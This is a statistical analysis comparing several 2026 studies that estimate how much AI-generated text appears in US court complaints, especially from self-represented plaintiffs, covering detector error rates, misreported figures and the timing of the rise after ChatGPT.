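If the detector's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct the share for them. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The flagged complaints consist of those with AI text that the detector caught and those without AI text that it wrongly flagged:

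observed share = true share × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

Rearranging gives

true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The false-positive rate can be estimated from the older complaints, of which Pangram flagged one in 800, or 0.125%. The highest false-negative rate that Shah and Levy quote is 3.8%. Correcting for both rates raises the share for early 2026 only slightly, from 18% to (0.18 − 0.00125) ÷ (1 − 0.00125 − 0.038), or 18.6%.

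But the 3.8% doesn't come from legal text, so it makes sense to try a much worse rate as well. The table uses 30%, which is an assumption and not a measurement:

| Calendar year | Share flagged | Corrected, if Pangram misses 3.8% | Corrected, if Pangram misses 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| 2024 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| 2025 | 10.5% | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| Early 2026 | 18.0% | 18.6% | 25.6% |

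In the last row, a 30% miss rate would mean that about 51 of the 200 complaints contained AI text and that Pangram missed 15 of them. Applying the same correction to the limits of the Wilson interval gives a range of 18.8% to 34.0%.

A miss rate of 30% is plausible. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* (2026), an article by researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, reports that detection rates are especially poor in professional fields such as law. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of boilerplate, which gives a detector less evidence to work with. The researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of California complaints, depending on its settings. Shah and Levy's detector flagged only about one in 800 of the older complaints, so it was not set to flag nearly everything, but its settings could still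 have been too strict and missed AI-generated text.

Pangram can miss much more than 30% of AI-written text in some kinds of documents. *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in mathematical writing, tested Pangram 4 on AI-written proofs extracted from PDFs. Going by its own labels, Pangram caught only 32.4% of them. If it missed complaints with AI text at the same rate, the true share of such complaints would be about 55%. This is an extreme case, because complaints have few formulas for the extraction to garble, but it shows that a miss rate measured on one kind of document is a poor guide to the miss rate on another.

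Correcting for false positives could lower the estimate, but not by much. If the false positive rate were 0.7%, the top of the interval for the older complaints, and the miss rate were 3.8%, the corrected share for early 2026 would still be 18.1%. False positives matter more for 2023, when the same rates would reduce the share from 1.0% to 0.3%.

### Why 18% is not a rate for self-represented people

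The pro se share of federal filings in FY2025 was 16.8%, and the share of complaints flagged in early 2026 was 18.0%. Although the two numbers are close, simple arithmetic suggests that they do not describe the same cases.

If the sample had the same pro se share as the courts, about 34 of the 200 complaints would come from pro se cases. Pangram flagged 36, so even if it had flagged every pro se complaint, at least two of the flagged complaints would have come from lawyers. The archive has a smaller share of pro se complaints than the courts do, so the number of lawyers' complaints among the 36 is probably higher.

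That argument depends on which pro se share is used. In the IDB series, the share is 19.9% for FY2025, or about 40 complaints out of 200, so all 36 flagged complaints could be pro se. If the share is below 18%, lawyers must have filed some of the flagged complaints.

Both shares are also slightly too high for this purpose, because they include cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer. In those cases the plaintiff's lawyer wrote the complaint. Without them, the C-13 share falls to about 15.3%, assuming the same split as in the IDB, and the IDB share falls to 18.2%:

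| Pro se share used | Expected pro se complaints in 200 | Fewest flagged complaints by lawyers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C-13, all pro se cases (16.8%) | 34 | 2 |
| C-13, self-represented plaintiffs only (about 15.3%) | 31 | 5 |
| IDB, all pro se cases (19.9%) | 40 | 0 |
| IDB, self-represented plaintiffs only (18.2%) | 36 | 0 |

In the last row, the expected number of pro se complaints equals the number of flagged complaints. A random sample could also contain a few more or fewer pro se complaints than expected, so the arithmetic can't prove that lawyers wrote any of the flagged complaints.

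It is still very likely that lawyers filed some of the 36 flagged complaints. For all 36 to be pro se, nearly every self-represented plaintiff in the sample would have to have used AI, and Pangram would have to have caught nearly all of them. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), Stanford researchers found signs of AI in 72% of self-represented complaints filed in Santa Clara County in 2026, and in about a third of those filed by attorneys. If Pangram flagged 72% of 40 pro se complaints, that would be 29 complaints, and lawyers would have filed the other seven. The comparison is rough because the Stanford figures come from a state court and a different method.

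Lawyers also get caught misusing AI fairly often. A database that 404 Media consulted while reporting on lawyers listed 1,353 court cases involving AI misuse. Of these, 804 were pro se, so the other 549 presumably involved mostly lawyers.

Without a breakdown, the 36 flags are compatible with almost any rate of AI use among self-represented plaintiffs. The following possibilities all assume 34 pro se complaints and 166 by lawyers:

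| Flagged pro se complaints | Flagged complaints by lawyers | Rate among pro se complaints | Rate among lawyers' complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36 | 0% | 22% |
| 6 | 30 | 18% | 18% |
| 17 | 19 | 50% | 11% |
| 34 | 2 | 100% | 1% |

Every row gives an overall share of 18%. The first and last rows are implausible, but the test can't rule them out. The second row is the only one in which 18% is also the rate for pro se complaints.

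### How the figure gets misreported

The most common mistake is to present the 18% as a share of pro se filings. This is easy to do because the test appears in a paper about self-represented litigants, and Shah and Levy introduce it as a way to check whether AI explains the rise in pro se cases. They state only briefly that the complaints are "either pro se or represented" and, later, that attorneys drafted some of them. eDiscovery Today reports that a "growing percentage of pro se filings" shows signs of AI text, but correctly describes the sample as federal civil complaints in the same bullet point.

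Georgetown Law's critique changes the meaning of a sentence it quotes from the paper. The original sentence is about "the share of complaints containing AI-generated text". The critique starts quoting at "AI-generated text" and inserts "in SRL federal filings" in square brackets, where SRL means self-represented litigant. A reader who trusts the quotation will think Shah and Levy limited the result to people without lawyers. The insertion matches the critique's mistaken description of all 1,600 documents as self-represented filings.

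Applying 18% to the 41,490 pro se filings of FY2025 gives about 7,500 suits with AI text, but the study doesn't support that number. The calculation mixes up the two groups and applies a rate from early 2026 to filings from October 2024 to September 2025. For federal pro se complaints alone, *The New Pro Se* used a different method and found net increases of 13.9% for complaints written from scratch and 4.3% for those on court forms.

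Other readers may mistake the 18% for a share of the 4.5 million cases. The Decoder makes this easy by writing that one in five complaints "now contains AI-generated text" and mentioning the 4.5 million lawsuits two sentences later. But 18% of 4.5 million is 810,000, which is more than all the non-prisoner cases filed from FY2023 to FY2025 (about 705,000, excluding Northern Florida). Most of the 4.5 million cases were also filed before ChatGPT existed.

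A realistic estimate is far smaller. At FY2025's pace, the courts would have received about 54,000 non-prisoner cases between 1 January and 20 March 2026. If the archive were representative and each case began with a complaint, 18% of them would be nearly 10,000 complaints, with a Wilson interval of about 7,000 to 13,000.

Headlines often describe complaints that contain some AI text as lawsuits written by AI, but a single AI-generated passage in a long complaint is enough to get it flagged. The headlines of MIT Technology Review's article and Harrison Dupré's Futurism article, *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"*, both use the phrase "AI-generated lawsuits". TechSpot is more careful and describes the complaints as "flagged as likely containing AI-generated text".

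Other studies that use Pangram distinguish between small and large amounts of AI text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* has separate categories for mixed and AI-generated articles. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) calculates the percentage of each book's text windows that Pangram labels as anything other than human-written. It classifies 0% as no AI text, up to 25% as "light" and more than 25% as "substantial." By that standard, a complaint with one flagged window out of twelve (8%) would count as light. Shah and Levy's 36 flagged complaints could be mostly light, mostly substantial or an even mix.

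## Do other ways of detecting AI text in complaints agree?

Different methods agree that AI text in complaints has become much more common since 2022, but their estimates of how common it is differ widely. Two other 2026 studies used different methods from Shah and Levy's. Or Cohen-Sasson, of the University of Miami School of Law, scored the writing style of federal complaints by self-represented plaintiffs. Researchers at Stanford calibrated AI detectors on court filings that cited nonexistent cases, a mistake typical of chatbots, and then tested complaints in state courts. The estimates range from 4.3% for federal complaints on court forms to 72% for complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in one California county.

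### Scoring the style of 12,842 complaints

The CourtListener complaints in Cohen-Sasson's paper, *The New Pro Se*, come only from civil rights cases and "other statutory" cases, which are a mix of suits under various federal laws. Cohen-Sasson chose these categories because self-representation had grown most in them. Together they make up about 37% of non-prisoner filings.

The method doesn't use a trained detector. It relies on three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing:

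| Indicator | What it measures | AI text tends to be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence-length variability | How much the number of words varies from sentence to sentence | Lower |
| AI-marker words | How often the text uses words that chatbots favor ("delve" is the best-known example) | Higher |
| Lexical diversity | How many different words appear in a short stretch of text | Higher |

Three sentences of 5, 20 and 35 words have the same average length as three of 18, 20 and 22, but their standard deviation is about 12 words instead of 2. To measure lexical diversity, the software counts the different words in a 50-word window, divides by 50, moves the window along and averages the results. The fixed window keeps long complaints from scoring low just because longer texts repeat more words.

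Cohen-Sasson then ranked the complaints on each indicator, with higher ranks for more AI-like text, and flagged those with a combined score above 2.25. The paper describes this score as the average of the three ranks, but it must be their sum. A rank at the 75th percentile is 0.75, and three of them add up to 2.25. A complaint can fall short on one indicator and make up for it on the others, as these invented cases show:

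| Complaint | Sentence lengths | Marker words | Diversity | Score | Flagged? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2.40 | Yes |
| B | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 2.18 | No |

Some people write this way without AI, so a number of complaints from before ChatGPT also score above 2.25. Cohen-Sasson doesn't report how many. If the three ranks were unrelated and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the share above a threshold c (for c between 2 and 3) would be

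(3 − c)³ ÷ 6

which is 7.0% for a threshold of 2.25. That would be a terrible false-positive rate for a detector like Pangram, which flagged one of Shah and Levy's 800 older complaints. Cohen-Sasson deals with it by subtracting the share flagged before ChatGPT's release from the share flagged afterward.

The net rise was 13.9 percentage points for free-form complaints and 4.3 points for those on court forms. It was 9.8 points overall, which implies that somewhat more than half of the complaints were free-form. Cohen-Sasson expected a weaker result for the forms because their printed wording dilutes the plaintiff's own text and leaves less room to paste in a chatbot's prose.

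These net figures are not quite the share of complaints that people wrote with AI. Let a be that share, d the share of AI-drafted complaints that the score flags, and b the share of other complaints that it flags. Then

net rise = a × (d − b)

If the score catches 60% of AI-drafted complaints and wrongly flags 7% of the rest, a net rise of 13.9 points means people drafted about 26% of complaints with AI. If it catches all of them, the share is about 15%. Cohen-Sasson didn't measure what share of AI-drafted complaints the score catches, so 13.9% is best read as a low estimate.

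Even that reading assumes that people's own writing stayed the same. If the mix of disputes changed, or if self-represented plaintiffs picked up a chatbot's vocabulary from reading it, the subtraction would count the effect as AI drafting.

### Four checks on the score

Cohen-Sasson compared the flagged share of free-form complaints with two measures of the spread of AI. Across the quarters from 2023 to 2025, the share had a rank correlation of 0.936 with ChatGPT's weekly users and 0.944 with Google searches for "AI". A rank correlation of 1 means that the quarters rank in exactly the same order on both measures. These correlations are weak evidence, because anything that rose fairly steadily over those three years would also correlate strongly with ChatGPT use.

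The individual indicators also moved in the expected directions. In free-form complaints, sentence-length variability fell by 5.8%, marker words rose by 5.8% and lexical diversity rose by 1.0%. Changes this small would suggest AI drafting only if a minority of complaints had changed a lot, rather than nearly all of them changing slightly.

The overlap between the indicators helps to tell these apart. Before ChatGPT, 2.08% of complaints passed the 75th-percentile mark on all three. That is 1.33 times the 1.56% (0.25³) expected by chance if the indicators were unrelated. After ChatGPT's release, 8.31% passed all three, which is 2.60 times the chance level for that period. The features have become more concentrated in the same documents. A general drift toward a more AI-like style would not explain this, because it would raise the chance level too. This is the most convincing of the four checks,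 although a popular template that many plaintiffs copied could have a similar effect.

Finally, Cohen-Sasson moved the threshold. The last column here is a calculation from the formula above, not a result from the paper:

| Threshold | Net rise in free-form complaints (points) | Share flagged by chance, if the indicators are unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.00 | 15.4 | 16.7% |
| 2.25 | 13.9 | 7.0% |
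| 2.50 | 10.3 | 2.1% |

The rise appears at every threshold. At 2.25, about a third of the flagged complaints would probably have been flagged without any AI, compared with about a sixth at 2.50. The true proportions are likely slightly higher, since the indicators already overlapped a little before ChatGPT. These chance flags hardly affect the net rise, which subtracts them, but they do affect any comparison of flagged and unflagged complaints.

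None of the four checks used complaints that someone was known to have drafted with AI.

### Do courts dismiss flagged complaints more often?

Cohen-Sasson matched 97% of the complaints to their IDB records to see how the cases ended. Among closed free-form cases filed after ChatGPT's release, courts dismissed 61.1% of the 406 flagged complaints and 53.6% of the 1,911 unflagged ones. These figures leave out voluntary dismissals and settlements. Flagged cases also ended sooner. 47.8% of them closed before the defendant answered the complaint, compared with 39.0% of unflagged cases. Plaintiffs won too rarely to compare the two groups, in about 3 of 47 judgments for flagged complaints and 28 of 333 for unflagged ones.

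The flagged complaints still looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, against 4.40 in unflagged complaints. Cohen-Sasson suggests that chatbots supply citations more readily than the specific facts that federal judges require. Easier drafting may also lead people to file weaker cases, and chatbots that tend to agree with their users may make a weak claim look strong. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

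There is also a less interesting explanation, which is that the flagged complaints are newer. The flagged share rose throughout the period, so right-censoring affects flagged cases more, and the recent cases that have already closed are often dismissals. Cohen-Sasson warns that many recent cases are still pending, but compares all closed cases from the post-ChatGPT period together. In this invented example, half of all complaints end in a quick dismissal and the other half settle after two years, whether or not they have a flag:

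| | Flagged complaints closed so far | Dismissed | Unflagged complaints closed so far | Dismissed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 older complaints, 10 flagged | 10 | 5 | 90 | 45 |
| 100 recent complaints, 30 flagged | 15 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| Total | 25 | 20 (80%) | 125 | 80 (64%) |

The flag doesn't affect any case here, yet flagged complaints have a dismissal rate 16 points higher. A fixed window like Shah and Levy's 180 days would remove most of the problem. The error could also go the other way, because complaints flagged by chance would make any real difference look smaller. The 7.5-point gap therefore justifies further study but doesn't measure how AI affects a case.

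The finding that flagged complaints come more often from first-time filers is more reliable. Among flagged free-form complaints, 79.4% came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of unflagged ones. Timing would tend to shrink this gap, because plaintiffs who sue late in the period have had more time to appear before. Fee waivers, a rough sign of low income, were about equally common in both groups.

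### Cohen-Sasson's separate count of filings

The pro se plaintiff share rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release to 16.94% afterward. These figures come from IDB records and don't depend on the style score. Pro se plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 cases per quarter before the release and 6,423 after, an increase of 54.7%, while represented filings fell by 3.2%.

Cohen-Sasson then asked whether the share jumped at ChatGPT's release or began to climb faster. An interrupted time-series model can separate the two:

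pro se share = starting level + old slope × time + jump × after + extra slope × time since release

"After" is 0 before the release and 1 from then on, and "time since release" stays at 0 until the release. The estimated jump was 1.09 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.171). If there were no real jump, an estimate at least that large, up or down, would occur about 17% of the time.

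The change in slope was much clearer. Before the release, the pro se share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Afterward it rose by about 3 points a year, and by the end of FY2025 it was roughly eight points above the earlier trend. Adjusting for COVID-19 hardly changed this. The pattern fits a technology that people adopt gradually, but it also fits other causes that built up over the same years.

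Cohen-Sasson also controlled for the district and the general type of suit, and found that the odds of a case having a pro se plaintiff were 1.364 times as high after the release. Without those controls, the rise from 11.33% to 16.94% means the odds were about 1.60 times as high. An increase of 1.364 times would have raised the share to only about 14.8%. Part of the rise therefore coincided with changes in where people sue and what they sue about, although a surge of pro se civil rights suits would itself change that mix.

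### How Stanford calibrated its detectors

Neither Shah and Levy nor Cohen-Sasson had a set of legal documents known to contain AI text, so neither could measure how much AI text their method misses. The Stanford researchers assembled such a set for *Detection Objection*, which Stanford HAI announced on 19 November 2026. They started from filings that judges had criticized for citing fictitious cases. Such citations suggest AI use because people sometimes misquote a precedent but rarely invent one with a plausible name and docket number.

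According to Focal News, the Stanford team combined nearly 1,000 filings with a set of controls to create a benchmark called PhantomDocket. The filings came from the AI Hallucination Cases database, which Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, credits to the French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker with 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026.

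Stanford HAI reports that two existing detectors, Pangram and EditLens, either failed to detect AI text in the complaints automatically or needed extensive tuning. The researchers therefore developed ScoreMix, a calibration method that estimates how many filings look more like those with fabricated citations than like those from before ChatGPT.

The name suggests that ScoreMix treats new filings as a mixture of the two kinds. A simple calculation of that type would work like the earlier correction for a detector's mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector gives a high score to 60% of the filings with fabricated citations and to 10% of the pre-ChatGPT filings. If it gives a high score to 30% of new complaints, the estimated share with AI text is

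(30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) = 40%

Cohen-Sasson's baseline correction covers only the subtraction of the 10%, because dividing by 50 requires filings known to contain AI text.

The weak point is the choice of AI filings. Someone who leaves an invented case in a court document probably didn't edit the rest carefully, so these filings may contain chatbot prose with unusually little editing. A lawyer who rewrites a chatbot's draft and checks every citation will produce something closer to an older filing, and the method may not count it. Stanford HAI accordingly describes the estimates as conservative. Many of the reference filings may be motions or briefs, which cite more cases than complaints do. If so, the result depends on how well the controls match them.

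### More than a third of Santa Clara complaints

The study covers four state courts. In Santa Clara County, the share of examined complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives the same figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco and notes that the figure excludes debt-collection cases. Excluding them probably raises the percentage, since debt collectors file many complaints from fixed templates.

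Unlike Shah and Levy, the Stanford researchers report separate results for people with and without lawyers. In Santa Clara, the figure for self-represented complaints rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News, while the figure for attorneys was about a third.

These numbers imply that lawyers filed most of the AI-assisted complaints, even though self-represented plaintiffs used AI far more often. For self-represented plaintiffs to account for half of the AI-assisted complaints, they would need to file about 31% of all complaints. The overall share with AI text would then be about 45%, which is probably too high to be described as "more than a third". If the overall share were 36%, self-represented plaintiffs would have filed only about 8% of the complaints examined.

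The result supports Shah and Levy's assumption that people without lawyers use AI more, at least in one county near much of the AI industry.

### What if the detector's settings had been different?

The Stanford team's results for the same 2026 Santa Clara complaints ranged from 10% to 98%, depending on one detector's settings. Researchers choose such settings in different ways, even when they use Pangram.

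*IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas, counts a text as AI when Pangram 4's AI-generated fraction plus half its AI-assisted fraction is at least 0.5. For several other detectors, it uses a cutoff that flags 1% of 80,000 human documents. *SnapJudge* used Pangram's own labels in one test and a new cutoff in another, at which Pangram flags 0.1% of human texts. A complaint that Pangram labels 10% AI-generated and 20% AI-assisted would score 0.2 under the *IdeaLens* rule and count as human, but Shah and Levy would have flagged it because they flagged complaints containing any AI text.

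Shah and Levy report one detector at one setting, so a reader can't see how far the 18% would move. Their check on 800 older complaints would reveal a setting that is too loose, but not one that is too strict. The following invented settings show how much that leaves open. They all apply to the same detector and the same new complaints, of which 40% contain AI text:

| Setting | AI complaints caught | Older complaints flagged | New complaints flagged |
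| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict | 25% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Moderate | 85% | 2% | 35% |
| Loose | 99.5% | 97% | 98% |

The strict setting does best on the older complaints, even though it misses three quarters of the AI text. Stanford's experience with Pangram on legal filings adds to this concern, but it doesn't show how the detector would perform with Shah and Levy's broad rule or on their complaints.

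Missed AI text affects the measured growth from year to year less than it affects the share measured in any one year. If Pangram missed the same proportion of AI text each year, however large, the true share would still have risen about fivefold between 2024 and early 2026. But if the miss rate changed as new chatbots appeared, the measured trend would be distorted.

Shah and Levy could answer much of the question by repeating the test with several cutoffs, as Cohen-Sasson did, and reporting the share of old and new complaints flagged at each. If they kept Pangram's scores, they wouldn't need to run the detector again. This wouldn't measure the miss rate, which would require something like PhantomDocket.

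Georgetown Law's critique objects to detection tools partly because Shah and Levy's first recommendation is to repeat their study with state court data. The Stanford study suggests this is feasible if researchers first calibrate the detector on legal documents.

### The estimates side by side

| Study | Complaints | Period | Method | Estimated share with AI text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and Levy | 200 federal complaints, with and without lawyers | January to March 2026 | Pangram, counting any AI text | 18.0% |
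| *The New Pro Se* | Free-form federal pro se complaints in two case categories | 30 November 2022 to September 2025 | Style score, minus the pre-ChatGPT rate | 13.9% |
| *The New Pro Se* | The same, on court forms | Same | Same | 4.3% |
| Stanford | Santa Clara County complaints, with and without lawyers | 2026 | Detectors calibrated on filings with fabricated citations | More than a third |
| Stanford | Santa Clara complaints by self-represented plaintiffs | 2026 | Same | 72% |
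| Stanford | Santa Clara complaints by attorneys | 2026 | Same | About a third |

The three rates in this table measure different quantities, so averaging them would be a mistake. The different periods they cover could alone explain much of the spread. Shah and Levy's rate rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 18.0% in early 2026. Cohen-Sasson's 13.9% is an average over almost three years of rapid growth. The net rate would have reached about 28% by the end of that period if it had climbed in a straight line from zero and the number of complaints had stayed the same.

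The mix of plaintiffs matters about as much. Leaving out attorneys' complaints more than doubles the 2026 estimate for Santa Clara. State and federal courts also hear different disputes, and a county in Silicon Valley is not typical of the country. If the federal courts had the same share of AI text as Santa Clara, say 36%, Pangram would have had to miss half of the complaints that contained it.

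The percentages also measure different things. Shah and Levy can count a complaint because of one AI-generated passage, while Cohen-Sasson's score reflects the style of the whole complaint and would probably miss a single pasted paragraph. The Stanford estimate counts complaints that resemble documents with fabricated citations.

The studies' agreement that AI text was rare before ChatGPT is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three methods should give results near zero for those years. Cohen-Sasson subtracts the older complaints' rate, and Stanford uses pre-ChatGPT filings as its reference for human writing. Only Shah and Levy tested old complaints with a detector they had not adjusted to them, and they found almost no AI text. The agreement on the rise after 2022 is more informative, particularly because Stanford collected its complaints from county courts, while the other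 two studies relied on CourtListener and could share its biases. Running Pangram, the style score and Stanford's calibrated detectors on the same complaints would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the methods.

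## How did the study date the rise against ChatGPT's release?

Shah and Levy marked two product releases on their charts and compared the years before with the years after, but they did not estimate when the rise began. They say pro se filings jumped from FY2023 on, but the first clearly unusual year in their figures is FY2024, which started ten months after ChatGPT came out.

### Two releases that don't line up with fiscal years

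OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a much stronger model, in March 2023. Shah and Levy think GPT-4 made passable legal drafting much easier. They cite research in which it scored at roughly the 75th percentile on the bar exam, above the passing mark in every jurisdiction that uses the test.

| Fiscal year | Begins | Position relative to the releases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1 October 2021 | Entirely before both |
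| 2023 | 1 October 2022 | Two months before ChatGPT, then ten months after it, including about six and a half with GPT-4 |
| 2024 | 1 October 2023 | Entirely after both |
| 2025 | 1 October 2024 | Entirely after both |

Shah and Levy treat FY2023 as a post-AI year in the filing counts, although its first 60 days came before ChatGPT's release. This makes any early effect look slightly smaller. If pro se filings had jumped by 12% on the day of the release and stayed at that level, the increase for the whole fiscal year would have been 10%.

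The other analyses divide time differently. The docket analysis uses calendar quarters and counts all of October to December 2022 as post-AI, while the detector test uses calendar years and counts the same three months as pre-AI. Cohen-Sasson avoided the problem in *The New Pro Se* by splitting cases at a filing date of 30 November 2022. Shah and Levy could do the same with the IDB.

### The "pre-AI period" changes from one result to the next

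| Pre-AI window | What Shah and Levy use it for |
| --- | --- |
| FY2005–FY2022 | C-13 filing counts and shares, and each state's earlier peak |
| FY2008–FY2022 | Each district's earlier peak |
| FY2015–FY2022 | Which side lacked a lawyer, and the pro se share of each type of suit |
| FY2015–FY2019 | How long cases lasted |
| First quarter of 2017 to third quarter of 2022 | Docket entries |
| Calendar years 2019–2022 | AI text in complaints |

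They explain only one of these choices, in a footnote. The window for case durations stops at FY2019 because COVID-19 slowed cases down. The same footnote calls FY2015–FY2023 the "usual" pre-AI window. That window would include the ten months after ChatGPT's release, and no other result uses it, so "FY2023" is probably a mistake for FY2022.

The choice of window matters because filings fell during the pandemic. A baseline made up mostly of pandemic years is low, so the later rise looks larger. The C-13 count for FY2025, 41,490 pro se filings, gives these growth rates:

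| Starting point | Pro se filings | Growth to FY2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FY2012 | 26,859 | about 55% |
| FY2019 | 25,710 | 61% |
| FY2005–FY2022 average | 23,210 | 79% |
| FY2021 | 20,932 | 98% |

*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), a study of the same C-13 data for 89 districts, shows the problem with using a single year as the baseline. It reports that self-represented cases grew by 86% from FY2022 but by 62% from FY2019, while represented cases rose by 21% from FY2022 but fell by 3% from FY2019.

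### Which series moved first?

| Series | Before ChatGPT | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro se filings (C-13, fiscal years) | 22,322 (FY2022) | 27,370 | 31,478 | 41,490 |
| Pro se share (C-13, fiscal years) | 11.6% (FY2022) | 11.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Pro se share (IDB, fiscal years) | 14.1% (FY2022) | 14.9% | 17.1% | 19.9% |
| Flagged complaints (calendar years) | 0.1% (2019–2022) | 1.0% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
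| Docket entries per pro se case | 16.9 (2017–2022) | not given | not given | 23.3 (second quarter) |

The pro se share of cases in Table C-13 was flat in FY2023 and rose in FY2024. The number of pro se cases grew 23% in FY2023, but their share stayed flat because lawyers' filings also surged. About two thirds of the pro se increase only brought filings back to their FY2019 level, according to the U.S. Courts table for that year.

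A rough calculation can show which years were unusual. It uses the C-13 figures for nine earlier years, FY2011 to FY2015 and FY2019 to FY2022. If a new year follows the same pattern as n earlier ones, it should fall within this range about 95% of the time:

average ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the earlier years and t is 2.31 for nine years. The shares average 10.8% with a standard deviation of 0.68 points, which gives a range of 9.2% to 12.5%. For the number of filings, the same formula gives about 19,000 to 29,200. FY2023 is inside both ranges and FY2024 is outside both. The formula assumes that the years are independent, which isn't quite true, and the calculation leaves out FY2016 to FY2018, but 14.5% is still well above the upper limit of 12.5%.

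The detector results also first show a clear rise in 2024. Pangram flagged two of the 200 complaints from 2023 and one of the 800 older ones. If the true rate had stayed the same, each of those three flags would have had a one-in-five chance of falling in the 2023 sample, and two or more would have fallen there about 10% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a change. Pangram flagged seven complaints from 2024, against one of the older ones, a difference that would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 tries.

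AI text and pro se filings also grew at a similar pace. Pro se filings above the FY2022 level made up 2.1% of all filings in FY2023, 4.2% in FY2024 and 7.7% in FY2025. The share of complaints flagged for AI text was 1.0% in calendar year 2023, 3.5% in 2024 and 10.5% in 2025. With only 200 complaints a year, these numbers are too close to tell which rise came first. Some of the flagged complaints also came from lawyers.

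Shah and Levy write that docket activity rose last, with effects that "don't begin until 2025". That may be true of entries per case, but it can't be true of total pro se entries per court, which averaged 64% above the pre-AI level over the eleven quarters from late 2022 to mid-2025. Even if both quarters of 2025 had been as high as the second, which was 158% above that level, the nine earlier quarters would still have averaged about 43% above it. The total had therefore risen substantially before 2025, presumably because there were more cases.

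The study also dates docket activity by when the case began. A case filed in June 2025 counts in the second quarter, even though its entries run until December. The extra activity recorded for the latest quarter therefore took place between two and a half and three years after ChatGPT's release.

### Is gradual adoption a good explanation for the delay?

Shah and Levy say that the effects on dockets probably came late because technology takes time to spread. Elsewhere, they say that large language models have been adopted faster than any other technology in history, and link to an article about ChatGPT reaching 100 million users.

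Both can be true, since millions of people can try a chatbot without suing anyone. To use one for a lawsuit, a person needs a legal grievance and has to learn that a chatbot can help. For example, online groups began sharing instructions in 2023 for using AI to file immigration suits in Vermont, and pro se cases there more than tripled between FY2023 and FY2024.

The explanation fits almost any delay, which is a weakness. A jump in December 2022 would have looked like an immediate effect of ChatGPT, and a rise in 2024 or 2025 looks like gradual adoption. The timing would be clear evidence against AI as the cause only if the rise had begun before ChatGPT's release.

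### Did the rise start before ChatGPT?

Georgetown Law's critique says that it did. It dates the upward trend to 2021, "two years before ChatGPT's public launch", and argues that the trend matters even though the curve became steeper in 2024 and 2025. The launch was in November 2022, so the gap was shorter than that, but the share was indeed rising:

| Fiscal year | Pro se share (IDB) | Pro se share (C-13) | Pro se filings (C-13) |
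| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 14.1% | 10.8% | 25,710 |
| 2020 | 12.6% | 10.1% | 21,278 |
| 2021 | 12.5% | 9.9% | 20,932 |
| 2022 | 14.1% | 11.6% | 22,322 |

In the IDB, the share rose by 1.6 percentage points between FY2021 and FY2022, back to its FY2019 level. This looks like a recovery from the pandemic. A recovery could explain the return to 14%, but not the rise to 19.9% three years later.

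The C-13 share is harder to interpret because it was already above its pre-pandemic level in FY2022. It had risen because filings by parties with lawyers fell 20% between FY2019 and FY2022, while filings by people without lawyers fell only 13%.

Cohen-Sasson's figures also show an increase before the release. In *The New Pro Se*, self-represented plaintiffs account for 13.06% of filings in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, compared with 11.33% for the whole period since FY2008. Subtracting the long-run average from the latest share counts some of this earlier growth as post-ChatGPT growth. In the IDB series, measuring from FY2021 instead of FY2022 would increase the rise from 5.8 points to 7.4.

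### Were the previous two decades flat?

Everyone got access to chatbots at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group of people without them. Instead, they compare the courts with their own past, an argument they call "at best temporal stability". They write that the twenty years before GPT-4 look the same as the ten years before it, so the break after 2022 is unlikely to be part of an older trend.

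For the years before their own data, Shah and Levy rely on Gough and Taylor Poppe's *(Un)Changing Rates of Pro Se Litigation in Federal Court* (2020), which studied cases filed from 1999 to 2018. The non-prisoner pro se rate averaged 11.7% over that period, with a low of 9.9% in 2006 and a high of 13.8% in 2012. Shah and Levy describe the rate as "notably unperturbed by the Great Recession", but it rose by 3.9 points in the years around the recession. They also call the rate "remarkably unremarkable", though Gough and Taylor Poppe used that phrase for the burden of pro se litigation on the courts.

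Gough and Taylor Poppe did run a formal test for a trend, called the Mann-Kendall test. It compares every pair of years, adds one point if the later year is higher and subtracts one if it is lower. A total far from zero indicates a steady rise or fall. They found no significant trend in the non-prisoner rate. But the test can miss a temporary swing, as in this invented series of five yearly rates:

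10%, 12%, 14%, 12%, 10%

Four pairs go up, four go down and two are tied, so the total is zero even though the rate rose by 40% and then fell back.

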